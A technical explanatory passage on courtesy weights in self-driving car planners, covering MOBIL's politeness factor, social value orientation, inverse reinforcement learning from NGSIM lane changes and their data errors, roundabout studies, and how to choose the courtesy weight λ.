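The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) also has to infer whether an approaching car will yield. In one example on a motorway ramp, it infers that the car will not yield and waits until the lane is safe. In a separate test of merging from an adjacent lane, it completed 75 percent of merges, compared with 37.5 to 62.5 percent for four other planners. The test had only 20 runs, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

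### What a courteous car does with a wrong model

Errors in the model of the other driver's cost function matter only if they change the difference in cost between situations. If the model overstates the driver's cost by the same amount in every situation, the error disappears when the planner subtracts the comparison cost.

The simplest of these is misjudging how strongly a driver minds being disturbed. In the earlier three-plan merge, the courtesy term is 6 for cutting in tightly, 2 for leaving a larger gap and 0 for merging behind. At λ = 1 the robot car leaves the larger gap. Suppose the other driver is towing a caravan and minds every disturbance three times as much as the model predicts. The true totals are then 20, 10 and 7, so the car should merge behind. It still chooses the larger gap, which, compared with merging behind, improves its own part of the total by 3 but worsens the driver's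 by 6.

If the driver minds only a quarter as much as predicted, the true totals are 3.5, 4.5 and 7, and the car gives up 2 to spare the driver 1. This error has the same effect as a wrong courtesy weight. If drivers mind $k$ times as much as the model predicts, the car behaves as if its weight were $\lambda/k$. A car that uses one cost function for every driver will therefore be too pushy with some and too polite to others, and no single value of $\lambda$ can correct both.

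Predicting the wrong response can matter more than getting the strength of a preference wrong. Suppose the other driver might speed up to close the larger gap, and that attempting to merge would then have a cost of 20 for the robot car and an extra 15 for the driver. At λ = 1, the total is 35, compared with 6 if the driver makes room. If the driver speeds up with probability $p$, the expected total is 6 + 29$p$, so merging behind, at 7, is the better plan once $p$ exceeds about 3.4 percent. A planner that assumes a cooperative best response sets $p$ to zero, so it tries to merge even when the true probability is above that threshold.

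The worst errors are about what the other driver is trying to do. For example, a driver in the next lane may want to merge behind the self-driving car to reach an exit, while the car's model predicts that they want to merge ahead of it.

| Robot car's plan | Selfish cost | Driver's cost, according to the model | Driver's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Drop back to open a gap ahead | 5 | 3 | 8 |

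With a comparison cost of 3, keeping speed totals 4 + 2λ and dropping back totals 5. A selfish car keeps its speed, and the other driver pulls in behind it. A courteous car with λ above 0.5 drops back into the space the driver needed, which leaves both of them worse off. A higher λ would only make the car accept a greater cost to drop back.

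## Politeness factors and social value orientation

The courtesy term is one of several ways to make a self-driving car take other drivers' interests into account. About a decade before it, traffic engineers gave simulated drivers a "politeness factor" so that they would consider the cars behind them when changing lanes. Roboticists have also borrowed social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh others' outcomes against their own. All three approaches multiply someone else's gain or loss by a number. The resulting driving depends on how each approach measures that gain or loss, and on whether it counts gains at all.

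### The politeness factor in MOBIL

In 2007, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published MOBIL, a lane-changing rule for drivers in traffic simulations. The name stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". A simulated driver works out how the accelerations of nearby cars would differ if they changed lane instead of staying put. Besides the driver's own car, the rule covers the new follower, who would be directly behind after the change, and the old follower, who is directly behind now. Kreidieh, Farid and Oguchi (2022), in *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning*, write the condition for changing lane as

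$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{th}.$$

The subscripts $c$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the driver's own car, the new follower and the old follower. The tilde marks an acceleration after the lane change. The politeness factor is $p$, and the threshold $\Delta a_{th}$ keeps drivers from changing lanes for a trivial gain.

For example, suppose a lane change would raise the driver's own acceleration by 1.0 m/s². The new follower would lose 1.5 m/s², and the old follower, with more room ahead, would gain 0.3. Together, the followers lose 1.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the outcome depends on $p$:

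| Politeness factor | Total (m/s²) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Change lane |
| 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4 | Change lane |
| 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.04 | Stay |

The driver stops changing lane once $p$ reaches 0.75. Typical simulations use values between 0 and 0.5.

MOBIL also has a safety condition that applies whatever the value of $p$, even zero. As described in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008), it forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than about 4 m/s². The objective of Sun and colleagues instead treats safety as another weighted term.

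To predict the accelerations, MOBIL needs a car-following model, which is a formula for how people speed up and slow down behind another car. Kesting and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Drivers accelerate less as their speed $v$ approaches their desired speed $v_0$. They brake when the gap $s$ to the car ahead is too short compared with their desired gap $s^*$, which grows with their speed and with the rate $\Delta v$ at which they close in. For a normal driver, the overview sets the standstill gap $s_0$ to 2 metres, the preferred time gap $T$ to 1.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration $a$ to 1.4 m/s² and comfortable braking $b$ to 2 m/s².

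With these values, a follower travelling at 30 m/s with a desired speed of 120 km/h reaches the 4 m/s² braking limit at a gap of about 26 metres if both cars have the same speed, and at about 36 metres if the follower is 2 m/s faster. The safety condition therefore requires a larger gap when the follower is faster, without a separate rule for that case.

### How MOBIL differs from a courtesy term

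MOBIL adds the followers' gains and losses together, so one follower's gain can offset another's loss. In the example, the old follower's gain of 0.3 offsets part of the new follower's loss of 1.5. At a weight of 0.7, the total is 1.0 + 0.7 × (0.3 − 1.5) = 0.16, so the driver changes lane. If the rule instead clipped each follower's share separately, so that only losses counted, the total would be 1.0 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.05 and the driver would stay in lane.

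Counting other drivers' gains also leads drivers to do favours. Suppose a slow driver would lose 0.1 m/s² by moving over, the faster driver behind would gain 0.8 m/s², and the other lane is empty. With $p$ at 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 m/s², which exceeds the threshold, so the slow driver moves over. A term clipped to count only losses would never produce this lane change, however large its weight. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes the effect as intended, with a "pushy" driver inducing a slower one ahead to get out of the way.

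The rule always compares a lane change with staying in lane, which resembles the carry-on comparison. But as with an unclipped courtesy term, subtracting the baseline does not by itself change the car's choice.

A more important difference is that MOBIL uses accelerations at a single instant. For example, a driver might gain equally from moving left or right. On the left, the new follower would brake at 1.5 m/s² for one second and lose 1.5 m/s. On the right, the new follower would brake at 1.0 m/s² for four seconds and lose 4 m/s. MOBIL favours moving right because the initial braking is gentler. A planner that added up the lost speed over a long enough horizon would favour moving left.

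An instantaneous measure can still account for what is about to happen. In the earlier example, a car merged 12 metres ahead of another driver while going 1.5 m/s slower, and a planner with a one-second horizon treated the merge as harmless. If the driver behind is going 10 m/s and wants to go 50 km/h, the Intelligent Driver Model predicts immediate braking of about 3.5 m/s², because the gap is far shorter than the driver wants. MOBIL would count this braking in full. Because the car-following formula supplies this prediction, its quality depends on how well the formula describes the driver.

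MOBIL measures everyone's interests in metres per second squared, so $p = 1$ has a clearer meaning than λ = 1. But equal accelerations may not matter equally to everyone. Kesting and colleagues set a lorry's maximum acceleration at 0.7 m/s², half that of a normal car, so a lorry driver takes longer to regain lost speed.

The MOBIL rule also covers fewer decisions. A polite MOBIL driver can decline to change lane, but can choose a merge that leaves a larger gap only by waiting for a better moment. Politeness does not make the driver slow down to let somebody in, because the car-following model controls speed and responds only to the vehicle ahead.

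Engineers have since adapted MOBIL for self-driving cars. The original rule ignores queues far ahead, and Kreidieh and colleagues at Toyota and Berkeley wanted cars that receive radio warnings to avoid such queues. For each lane, they calculate how the car would respond to an imaginary vehicle at the tail of the queue, moving at the average speed of traffic there. They then add the difference between the lanes to the rule's total, with its own weight.

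In simulations of a three-lane motorway with a slow or stopped vehicle in one lane, politeness alone held back the automated cars that practised it. Combining politeness with warnings improved traffic more on average and gave the automated cars a fairer share of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues found in other simulations that courteous vehicles could themselves benefit, particularly in heavy traffic. The share of the benefit matters when setting the politeness factor $p$, because passengers may not accept a car that improves other people's journeys but not their own.

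### Social value orientation as an angle

Psychologists measure social value orientation by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and another person. They can express the answer as an angle φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used this angle to define what a driver tries to maximise:

$$g = \cos\varphi\; r_{own} + \sin\varphi\; r_{other}$$

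where $r_{own}$ is the driver's own reward and $r_{other}$ is the other driver's. At 0° the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and care only about the other driver's. At −45° they are competitive and want to come out ahead of the other driver. According to the surveys that Schwarting and colleagues cite, roughly 40 percent of people are individualistic (egoistic, in their terms) and 50 percent prosocial.

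For any angle between −90° and 90°, the formula is equivalent to

$$g = \cos\varphi\,\big(r_{own} + \tan\varphi\; r_{other}\big).$$

Here $\cos\varphi$ is a positive number that is the same for every plan, so it has no effect on which plan scores best. In terms of costs, a robot car with this objective minimises

$$C_{self} + \tan\varphi\; C_H.$$

This is the courtesy term without clipping, with λ = tan φ. It omits the comparison cost, but without clipping that cost would not affect the choice.

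The earlier merge example shows the correspondence. Its three plans have costs of 2, 4 and 7 for the robot car, and 9, 5 and 3 for the other driver.

| Orientation | φ | λ = tan φ | What the robot car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1 | Cuts in tightly |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | Cuts in tightly |
| Between egoistic and prosocial | 30° | 0.58 | Leaves a larger gap |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1 | Leaves a larger gap |
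| Between prosocial and altruistic | 60° | 1.73 | Merges behind |
| Altruistic | 90° | No finite value | Merges behind |

The car switches to the larger gap at 26.6° and to merging behind at 56.3°. The tangents of these angles are 0.5 and 1.5, the values of λ given earlier for the same switches.

The social value orientation angle covers two attitudes that the courtesy term excludes. A competitive car has a negative λ, so it will accept a higher cost to itself to make another driver worse off. A fully altruistic car ignores its own cost, which no finite λ can achieve. Schwarting and colleagues impose safety as a separate constraint, so the car doesn't rely on its own cost to avoid crashing.

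λ rises much faster with the angle at large angles than at small ones. Going from 0° to 5° raises λ by less than 0.1, while going from 80° to 85° doubles it from 5.7 to 11.4. An engineer who tunes a car by angle therefore needs to be careful near the altruistic end.

Names like "prosocial" can also be misleading. In a psychology experiment, both people's rewards are usually sums of money or points, so an angle of 45° means equal concern for both. In a self-driving car, the meaning of 45° depends on how the designers scaled the two rewards, as does the meaning of λ = 1.

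### Estimating the angle from recorded merges

Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict other drivers. They first learned the reward functions from recorded traffic by inverse reinforcement learning. For each possible angle, they then calculated the paths two drivers would take if each responded optimally to the other, with neither acting as leader. The closer a predicted path was to the one the driver had taken, the more probable they considered that angle. They used the most probable angle to predict what the driver would do next.

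They tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US 101. In the baseline, each driver planned a path while treating other cars as moving obstacles that would keep to their lanes. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position relative to that baseline.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
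| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

Modelling the drivers' reactions reduced the squared error by about 5 percent. Using a fixed angle brought the reduction to 18 percent, and updating the angle brought it to 25 percent. That 25 percent reduction corresponds to a fall of about 13 percent in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

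The improvement does not prove that the angle measures concern for others, because almost any number that a planner can adjust for each driver will improve its predictions somewhat. The estimates also changed quickly. In one recorded merge, a driver on the main road looked egoistic at two seconds and more prosocial at five, when they dropped back to open a gap. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. Psychologists treat social value orientation as a personal trait, which is unlikely to change twice within a few seconds. The estimate may partly reflect things that the reward function leaves out, such as when the driver noticed the merging car.

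The same problem affects their finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them (P < 0.002). A driver whose lane is ending has a strong reason to push in. If the learned reward gives that urgency too little weight, the method will attribute the behavior to a wish to do better than the other driver.

A planner also can't estimate the angle until the cars affect each other. Schwarting and colleagues simulated a merge in which the other driver's true angle was 80°. The estimate was inaccurate at first and settled near the true value only as the robot car approached the end of its lane, which left the car less time to use the estimate.

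### Merging planners that use the angle

A planner can use social value orientation to predict how considerate another driver will be or to decide how considerate the self-driving car should be, but only the second use makes it courteous.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, used it for prediction. They replaced the continuous angle with four categories, each with fixed weights on the driver's own reward and on other drivers' rewards:

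- Altruistic: 0 and 1
- Prosocial: ½ and ½
- Egoistic: 1 and 0
- Competitive: ½ and −½

Drivers in this model also differ in how much they care about headway, travel time and effort. The planner initially treats every combination of these preferences as equally likely. Each time it observes a driver's movement, it raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the movement well.

The robot car's reward covers only avoiding collisions and merging quickly, so the car is selfish in the sense used here, however accurately it models other drivers' generosity. Li and colleagues mention that designers could add other drivers' travel time to the reward. Their planner completed all 75 merges in a test on recorded German motorway traffic, where the other cars could not react to it.

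*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, extends the planner with a neural network that imitates the driver model and runs faster. On 6,774 recorded trajectories, the driver model's mean error stayed below 4 metres, roughly the length of a car, for predictions up to nine seconds ahead. The planner again completed all 75 merges.

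In one simulation, a selfish robot car first slows down to merge behind another driver, who is altruistic and also slows down to make room. The car correctly estimates that the driver is altruistic, so it speeds up and merges ahead instead. This was reasonable, since the driver had offered the space. But a car rewarded only for its own progress will accept such offers however much they inconvenience the other driver, and most of that inconvenience will fall on generous drivers.

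*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) instead put the angle into the robot car's own reward. Poots used reinforcement learning to train cars to join a simulated motorway from a ramp, with angles ranging from egoistic to altruistic. The cars entered the ramp at 13 m/s and had to merge into traffic moving at about 26 m/s. During training, half of the drivers in the nearest lane were uncooperative. The robot car could choose one of 13 levels of acceleration and braking, or change lane.

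The reward for the surrounding drivers includes the term

$$w_5 \min(V_{EGO} - V_{T1},\, 0)$$

where $V_{EGO}$ is the robot car's speed, $V_{T1}$ is the speed of the driver behind and $w_5$ is a weight. If the robot car merges 3 m/s slower than that driver, the term is −3$w_5$. If it merges faster, the term is zero. It therefore works like clipping, because the robot car loses reward for holding somebody up but gains none for pulling away from them. A planner can combine an angle with clipping in this way, and λ = tan φ then no longer tells us everything about how it treats others.

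Poots reports that the prosocial car, set to 45°, matched or beat earlier systems on collisions and avoided near misses. The Intelligent Driver Model simulated all the other drivers, and the weights inside the two rewards affected what 45° meant in practice. The results support including other drivers in the reward, but they don't show that 45° would be right for a different planner.

### When the choice of formula changes the plan

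If a planner always picks the best-scoring plan and never clips, replacing λ with an angle only changes how the weight is expressed. The same is true of a politeness factor if the planner applies it to the same costs over the same horizon. An engineer can then use whichever number is easiest to explain.

Clipping can change the robot car's plan. In the merge example, a robot car that uses the angle φ without clipping would hold back the third car whenever φ is above about 51°, the angle at which λ passes 1.25. With a clipped courtesy term and a comparison cost of 3, the robot car would never hold back the third car.

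The formulas can also give different predictions when a planner treats better responses as more likely rather than certain, as Wang and colleagues did. The factor $\cos\varphi$ then matters because it shrinks the differences between the options' scores, which makes the predicted driver less consistent. Suppose a prosocial driver can either make room or hold their speed, and making room raises the two drivers' combined reward by 2. If the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its score, the predictions are as follows.

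| Weights on own and other's reward | Difference in score | Chance of making room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (λ = 1) | 2 | 88% |
| 0.71 and 0.71 (φ = 45°) | 1.41 | 80% |
| ½ and ½ (the four-category model) | 1 | 73% |

All three rows describe a driver who gives both people equal weight. Yet a planner that merges only if the driver is at least 75 percent likely to make room would merge in the first two cases and wait in the third. To move a weight from one of these models to another without changing the predictions, an engineer also has to adjust β, the number that sets how closely drivers follow their rewards.

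## Whether human drivers are courteous, and how to set the weight

An engineer who adds a courtesy term to a self-driving car's objective must choose its weight, λ. One option is to copy human drivers, provided that they are courteous and recordings of their driving show how courteous. Sun and colleagues tested this on recorded lane changes from a Californian motorway. A cost function with a courtesy term matched the human paths better than a selfish one, but the result has other possible explanations.

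### Working back from driving to costs

Inverse reinforcement learning works back from recorded driving to the cost function behind it. The version that Sun and colleagues used assumes that people usually choose cheap motions, though not always the cheapest:

$$P(\text{motion}) = \frac{e^{-C(\text{motion})}}{\sum_{\text{all motions}} e^{-C}}.$$

Since the cost $C$ is a weighted sum of features, changing the weights changes how probable each recorded motion is. The method searches for the weights that make the full set of recordings most probable.

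The earlier merge example shows how this could reveal a courtesy weight. Its three plans have selfish costs of 2, 4 and 7 and courtesy terms of 6, 2 and 0. Suppose a human in the robot car's position chooses the second plan, merging with a larger gap.

| λ | Probability of merging with a larger gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 67% |
| 2 | 27% |

The best estimate of the courtesy weight λ is about 0.95. With a much lower weight, the model predicts tight cut-ins too often, and with a much higher one, it predicts merging behind too often. A single merge is weak evidence of the weight, because even at the best estimate the model predicts that a third of drivers would have done something else.

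Real motions vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over every motion the driver might have made, which is too hard to calculate exactly. Sun and colleagues assumed that each recorded motion was at a local minimum of the driver's cost and approximated the cost around it with a quadratic, for which the integral has an exact formula. The method therefore mainly compares each recorded motion with slight variations of it. It can indicate whether a driver would have preferred to steer more gently, but provides little evidence about whether they considered merging behind instead.

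### The lane-change test

Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, from the US Department of Transportation's Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) recordings. They treated the person changing lanes as the robot car and the driver behind in the new lane as the other driver. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes. Both included speed, comfort, distance to the goal and safety, and one also included the courtesy term.

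Simulated cars then repeated the remaining 53 lane changes using each cost function. With the courteous one, their paths were closer on average to the human ones, and they left larger gaps between themselves and the driver behind. Testing on new lane changes matters because an extra feature almost always improves the fit to the training data, even if it doesn't reflect how people drive.

The extra feature also changed the other weights. The table gives each weight relative to the weight on distance to the goal.

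| Feature | Selfish fit | Fit with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Safety | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy (λ) | – | 98,900 |

(Sun and colleagues label the third weight as acceleration but define the feature as jerk.)

In the selfish fit, one unit of the speed feature counts as much as 36 units of jerk, but in the fit with courtesy it counts as much as only 0.003 units. The first cost function describes a driver in a hurry to reach the speed limit, and the second describes one who cares far more about driving smoothly. The two simulated cars therefore differ in much more than courtesy, and the second would probably change lanes more gently even if it ignored the driver behind.

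The selfish fit could have produced a high weight on jerk, and should have if smoothness alone explained the recordings. It did not, which is a reasonable argument that courtesy contributes something. The argument is not conclusive, because the fit maximised an approximate probability whereas the test measured the distance between paths, and a cost function can do poorly on the first and well on the second. Sun and colleagues do not report a simple check, which would be to set λ to zero in the courteous fit, keep the other weights and simulate the same 53 lane changes. If the paths hardly moved, courtesy would explain little of the improvement over the selfish fit.

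The courtesy term may also have made up for a weak safety feature. A person may leave a gap simply to avoid being hit from behind. The safety feature is $e^{-d}$, so at 10 metres the selfish fit adds a safety cost of only 0.0002, while the cost of distance to the goal is at least 1. If the researchers measured distance in full-size metres, the selfish car had almost no reason to stay clear of the driver behind. The other driver's cost also includes safety, and multiplying $e^{-10}$ by 98,900 gives about 4.5, so the courtesy term could have given the car changing lanes a stronger reason to leave a gap.

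Lane changes with nobody behind would help separate these explanations. Someone who drives gently out of courtesy could move over more sharply when the new lane is empty, but someone who likes a smooth ride would not.

The fitted λ is not a useful measure of how courteous people are. Taken literally, it would mean people accept almost 100,000 units of cost to spare a stranger one unit, so its size must largely reflect how the researchers scaled the features.

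### Errors in the recordings

Researchers have found serious errors in the NGSIM recordings, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) presented as the most detailed and accurate of their kind. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced drone recordings from German motorways, reports that the raw NGSIM data contain collisions that never happened and physically implausible speeds and accelerations.

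*Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that small errors in position become large errors in anything calculated from it. The NGSIM data contain ten positions per second, so without smoothing, a single position that is off by 10 centimetres changes the calculated speed by 1 m/s, the acceleration by up to 20 m/s² and the jerk by up to 300 m/s³. When Sun and colleagues added courtesy, the weight on jerk rose more than the weight on any other feature, and they do not describe how they smoothed the data.

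Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that cleaning the published positions was not enough to correct the errors. They later went back to the original video of Interstate 80 and reported their findings in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras for vehicle tracking* (2024). Seven cameras on a roof had each filmed part of the road. The NGSIM researchers cropped the pictures to make them meet edge to edge, but almost all of them overlapped slightly, which caused systematic errors in speed and acceleration where a vehicle passed from one camera's view to the next.

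Tracking errors can directly affect the lane-change data. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares the data with the video and shows a case in which the NGSIM software confused one vehicle with another after a lane change. *Act to Reason* (2021) uses speeds and accelerations from a cleaned version of the first 15 minutes. That version records each vehicle's lane but not its exact sideways position, so it can't show the path of a lane change.

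Sun and colleagues fitted both cost functions to the same recordings, so there is no obvious reason why these errors would favour courtesy. But the errors do make the individual weights hard to trust. Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again by hand for the first of the three recording periods, and repeating the test on their data would show whether the result holds. The result would still describe only about 550 metres of one motorway on one day in April 2005. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) lists noise, short recordings, limited coverage and regional driving habits among the weaknesses of NGSIM.

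### Estimates from roundabouts

In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang and colleagues look for courtesy in 219 recorded encounters between a car entering a roundabout and a car already in it. Of these, 168 came from an American roundabout with stop signs, 25 from an American one with yield signs and 26 from a German one with yield signs.

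The researchers assumed that each driver gives some weight to their own interests, to courtesy (not disturbing the other driver's plan) and to confidence (making the other driver predictable). Their method starts with many possible combinations of weights, raises the probability of those that fit the driver's latest movements and averages the result. The weights can therefore change during an encounter. The table shows the percentage of time each motive had the largest weight.

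| Drivers | Selfish | Courteous | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering, US, stop signs | 27 | 49 | 23 |
| Inside, same roundabout | 46 | 43 | 9 |
| Entering, US, yield signs | 30.9 | 31.0 | 38.2 |
| Entering, Germany, yield signs | about 35 | 14.4 | 50.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers show great courtesy whether or not they have the right of way. In most encounters, a driver's main motive changed no more than three times.

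These percentages don't measure only concern for others. The law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, but the method counts stopping as courteous because it leaves the other driver undisturbed. In one roundabout encounter, the entering driver braked almost to a halt while the driver already inside went through fast, and the method classified both as courteous. Wang and colleagues interpret speeding up inside the roundabout as a way to let others in sooner, but the driver could equally be in a hurry and prefer a higher speed than the model assumes.

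The results for drivers with priority are also surprising. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka used the clipped courtesy term to predict drivers' behavior in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They expected drivers with the right of way to usually care less about courtesy. At the stop signs the difference was small, 43 against 49 percent. At the American roundabout with yield signs, drivers inside behaved much like those inside the first roundabout, so they scored higher on courtesy than the drivers who had to give way to them. Either drivers with priority are unusually considerate, or the measure counts brisk driving as courtesy.

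Wang and colleagues also tested how well the motives predict movement at the stop-sign roundabout. Over one second, assuming pure courtesy gave a squared error 4.2 percent higher than assuming pure selfishness for entering drivers, and 10.7 percent higher for drivers already in the roundabout. Continually re-estimating the mixture of motives reduced the error for entering drivers by 16 to 19 percent compared with assuming pure selfishness. For drivers inside, the same method ranged from 3.4 percent better to 11.2 percent worse, depending on the initial guess. The initial guess that worked best was the average motives already estimated at that roundabout. The test therefore gives some support to mixed motives among entering drivers, but very little to the finding that drivers inside are courteous 43 percent of the time.

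The comparison between countries is even weaker. If the percentages referred to drivers instead of time, courtesy would have been the main motive for about 8 of 25 American drivers and 4 of 26 German ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also only one roundabout from each country, so differences in layout or traffic could explain the result.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) likewise finds that drivers' social preferences vary within one encounter and from person to person, but that the average for a particular driving task is stable. Recordings are therefore more likely to yield a typical weight for left turns or merges than a fixed weight for each driver. The study also suggests that drivers turning left sometimes act competitively when there is no urgent danger, to make clear that they won't yield. If so, driving well among people includes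 being assertive at the right moment, and a car that always gave way could confuse others.

### Courtesy as a setting for simulated drivers

A developer who wants to test a robot car against both selfish and considerate drivers needs some way to tell them apart in recordings. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Driver Character*, defined the courtesy of a driver's path $y_B$ as

$$\psi(y_B) = E[r_A \mid x, y_B] - E[r_A \mid x]$$

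where $x$ is the situation so far and $r_A$ is the other driver's reward, for which the researchers used average speed. The first term is the speed expected of the other driver given the path $y_B$. The second is the speed expected when that path is unknown. A positive value means that the path helps the other driver.

This measure has no clipping, and it compares an action with what drivers usually do in the same situation. Suppose the other driver would average 10 m/s if let through and 6 m/s if not, and three-quarters of drivers let them through. The expected speed is then 9 m/s, so letting them through scores +1 and going first scores −3. If 99 percent of drivers let them through, letting them through scores only +0.04.

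When predictions are accurate, the scores in any situation average to zero, as when three-quarters of them are +1 and one-quarter are −3. The measure can identify drivers who are more courteous than usual, but it can't show whether drivers in general are courteous, because the average would be zero however courteous they were.

Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict the other driver's path both with and without knowing $y_B$, and used it to score interacting cars in recordings released by the self-driving car company Waymo. Most scores were near zero, partly because many of the cars hardly affected each other. They then trained a second model to generate a path with any courtesy value they requested. A third model estimates which values are feasible in each situation, since a car with nobody near it can't be very courteous or very rude.

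The requested level correlated with the measured courtesy of the generated path at 0.60 over all the test situations, and at 0.79 over those with courtesy scores above 2 or below −2. As courtesy increased, the simulated driver slowed down to yield in some situations and sped up to get out of the way in others. In one merge, it moved over another lane. These differences came from the data, without a rule equating courtesy with braking. Chang (2026), in *Towards Scalable Simulation for Human-Centered Autonomy*, again emphasises that courteous driving varies with context.

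The correlations are less impressive than they look because the same prediction model both defined courtesy and measured the result. If the model wrongly predicts how people respond, the simulated driver will learn the error and still score well. Chang and colleagues point out that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation. For example, two cars may both slow down for a queue ahead. The model could learn that one car's slowing predicts the other's, and label the first driver selfish even though they didn't delay anyone.

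More recent simulators also let developers adjust how drivers treat each other. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) uses a model that interprets images and text to propose encounters, then generates the vehicles' paths. Its examples include a driver who slows down to let another change lanes and one who refuses to, holding their speed. Simulators like these can show how a robot car with a given λ copes with each kind of driver, but they can't determine which λ the car should have.

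### Choosing λ

The weight fitted to human driving depends on the units of its own cost function, so copying it is a less neutral choice than it seems. An engineer could instead copy something observable, for example by adjusting λ until drivers behind the robot car brake about as hard as they do behind human lane changers. This avoids the units problem but requires accurate recordings of that braking.

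A cost function learned from human drivers would also copy their faults. Sun and colleagues warn that it may describe human driving well but not be what we want a car to optimise. They think self-driving cars should perhaps be more considerate than today's drivers, and suggest setting the courtesy weight λ above the human level, particularly when the car has no passengers.

An empty car could use a higher λ because nobody on board minds the wait. Halving all the selfish costs has the same effect on the car's choice as doubling λ. In the merge example, a car with λ at 1 leaves the larger gap, but with its selfish costs halved it merges behind. However, the selfish costs include safety, which matters just as much to people outside an empty car, so it would be more precise to reduce only the weights on comfort and progress. Delays to an empty car can still inconvenience people, since it may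 be on its way to collect somebody and others may be waiting behind it.

Another approach is to ask the people affected. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, ran two small surveys about a "socially cohesive" car, which imitates surrounding drivers more strongly the more alike they behave. Participants watched videos of this car and an ordinary self-driving car in the same situations. In the first survey, the ordinary car hit a stalled vehicle that it had failed to detect, while the cohesive car swerved because everyone else had. The second survey left out the crash and kept the other three situations, in which the cohesive car moved over for an ambulance, exceeded the speed limit along with everyone else and mistakenly followed other cars off the motorway.

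Even without the crash, 83 percent of participants in the second survey would rather ride in the cohesive car, and 91 percent would rather share the road with it. The reported statistics imply 12 participants, so these are 10 and 11 people. Some described the car as "considerate". One wanted to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the cohesive one. If this preference were common, it would cause trouble, because buyers would choose selfish cars while hoping that everyone else chose courteous ones.

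The surveys tested imitation, not courtesy. Only the ambulance scene involved giving way to someone, and participants never had to give up their own time for another driver. The results suggest that people like cars that fit in with traffic, but don't provide a value for λ. Landolfi and Dragan chose the weight on cohesion in their own car to make its effect visible, and left a principled choice to future work.

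A survey could ask people directly how to trade a passenger's waiting time against another driver's hard braking. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 2 to each second its passenger waits and 8 to making another driver brake hard. If passengers would wait up to three seconds to spare a stranger that braking, λ should be 6/8, or 0.75. If other drivers think the car should wait up to ten seconds, λ should be 20/8, or 2.5. With the costs in the merge example, the car would leave the larger gap if λ were 0.75 and merge behind if λ were 2.5. The answers would put λ in units that people understand, but the designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

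## Courtesy towards several road users, and drivers who exploit it

Sun and colleagues defined their courtesy term for one human driver. With several drivers, they write in a footnote, the planner considers separately how each affects the robot car's utility. This leaves open what the car should do when a plan helps one driver and delays another. In their blocked-lane simulation, for instance, courtesy to an oncoming driver led the robot car to hold back a third vehicle, and the planner gave no weight to that vehicle's delay.

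### Letting one car in at the expense of five

Suppose a robot car on a main road can slow down to let a car out of a side road. Slowing down saves the joining driver 6 seconds but delays each of the five cars behind it by 2 seconds. The robot car's own delay is part of its selfish cost, so it is not in the table.

| Rule | Let the driver in | Carry on | Better for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the delays | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 | Carry on |
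| Count only the largest delay | 2 | 6 | Let in |
| Count only the nearest driver, if that is the joining driver | 0 | 6 | Let in |
| Count only the nearest driver, if that is the first one behind | 2 | 0 | Carry on |
| Add up the squared delays | 5 × 2² = 20 | 6² = 36 | Let in |

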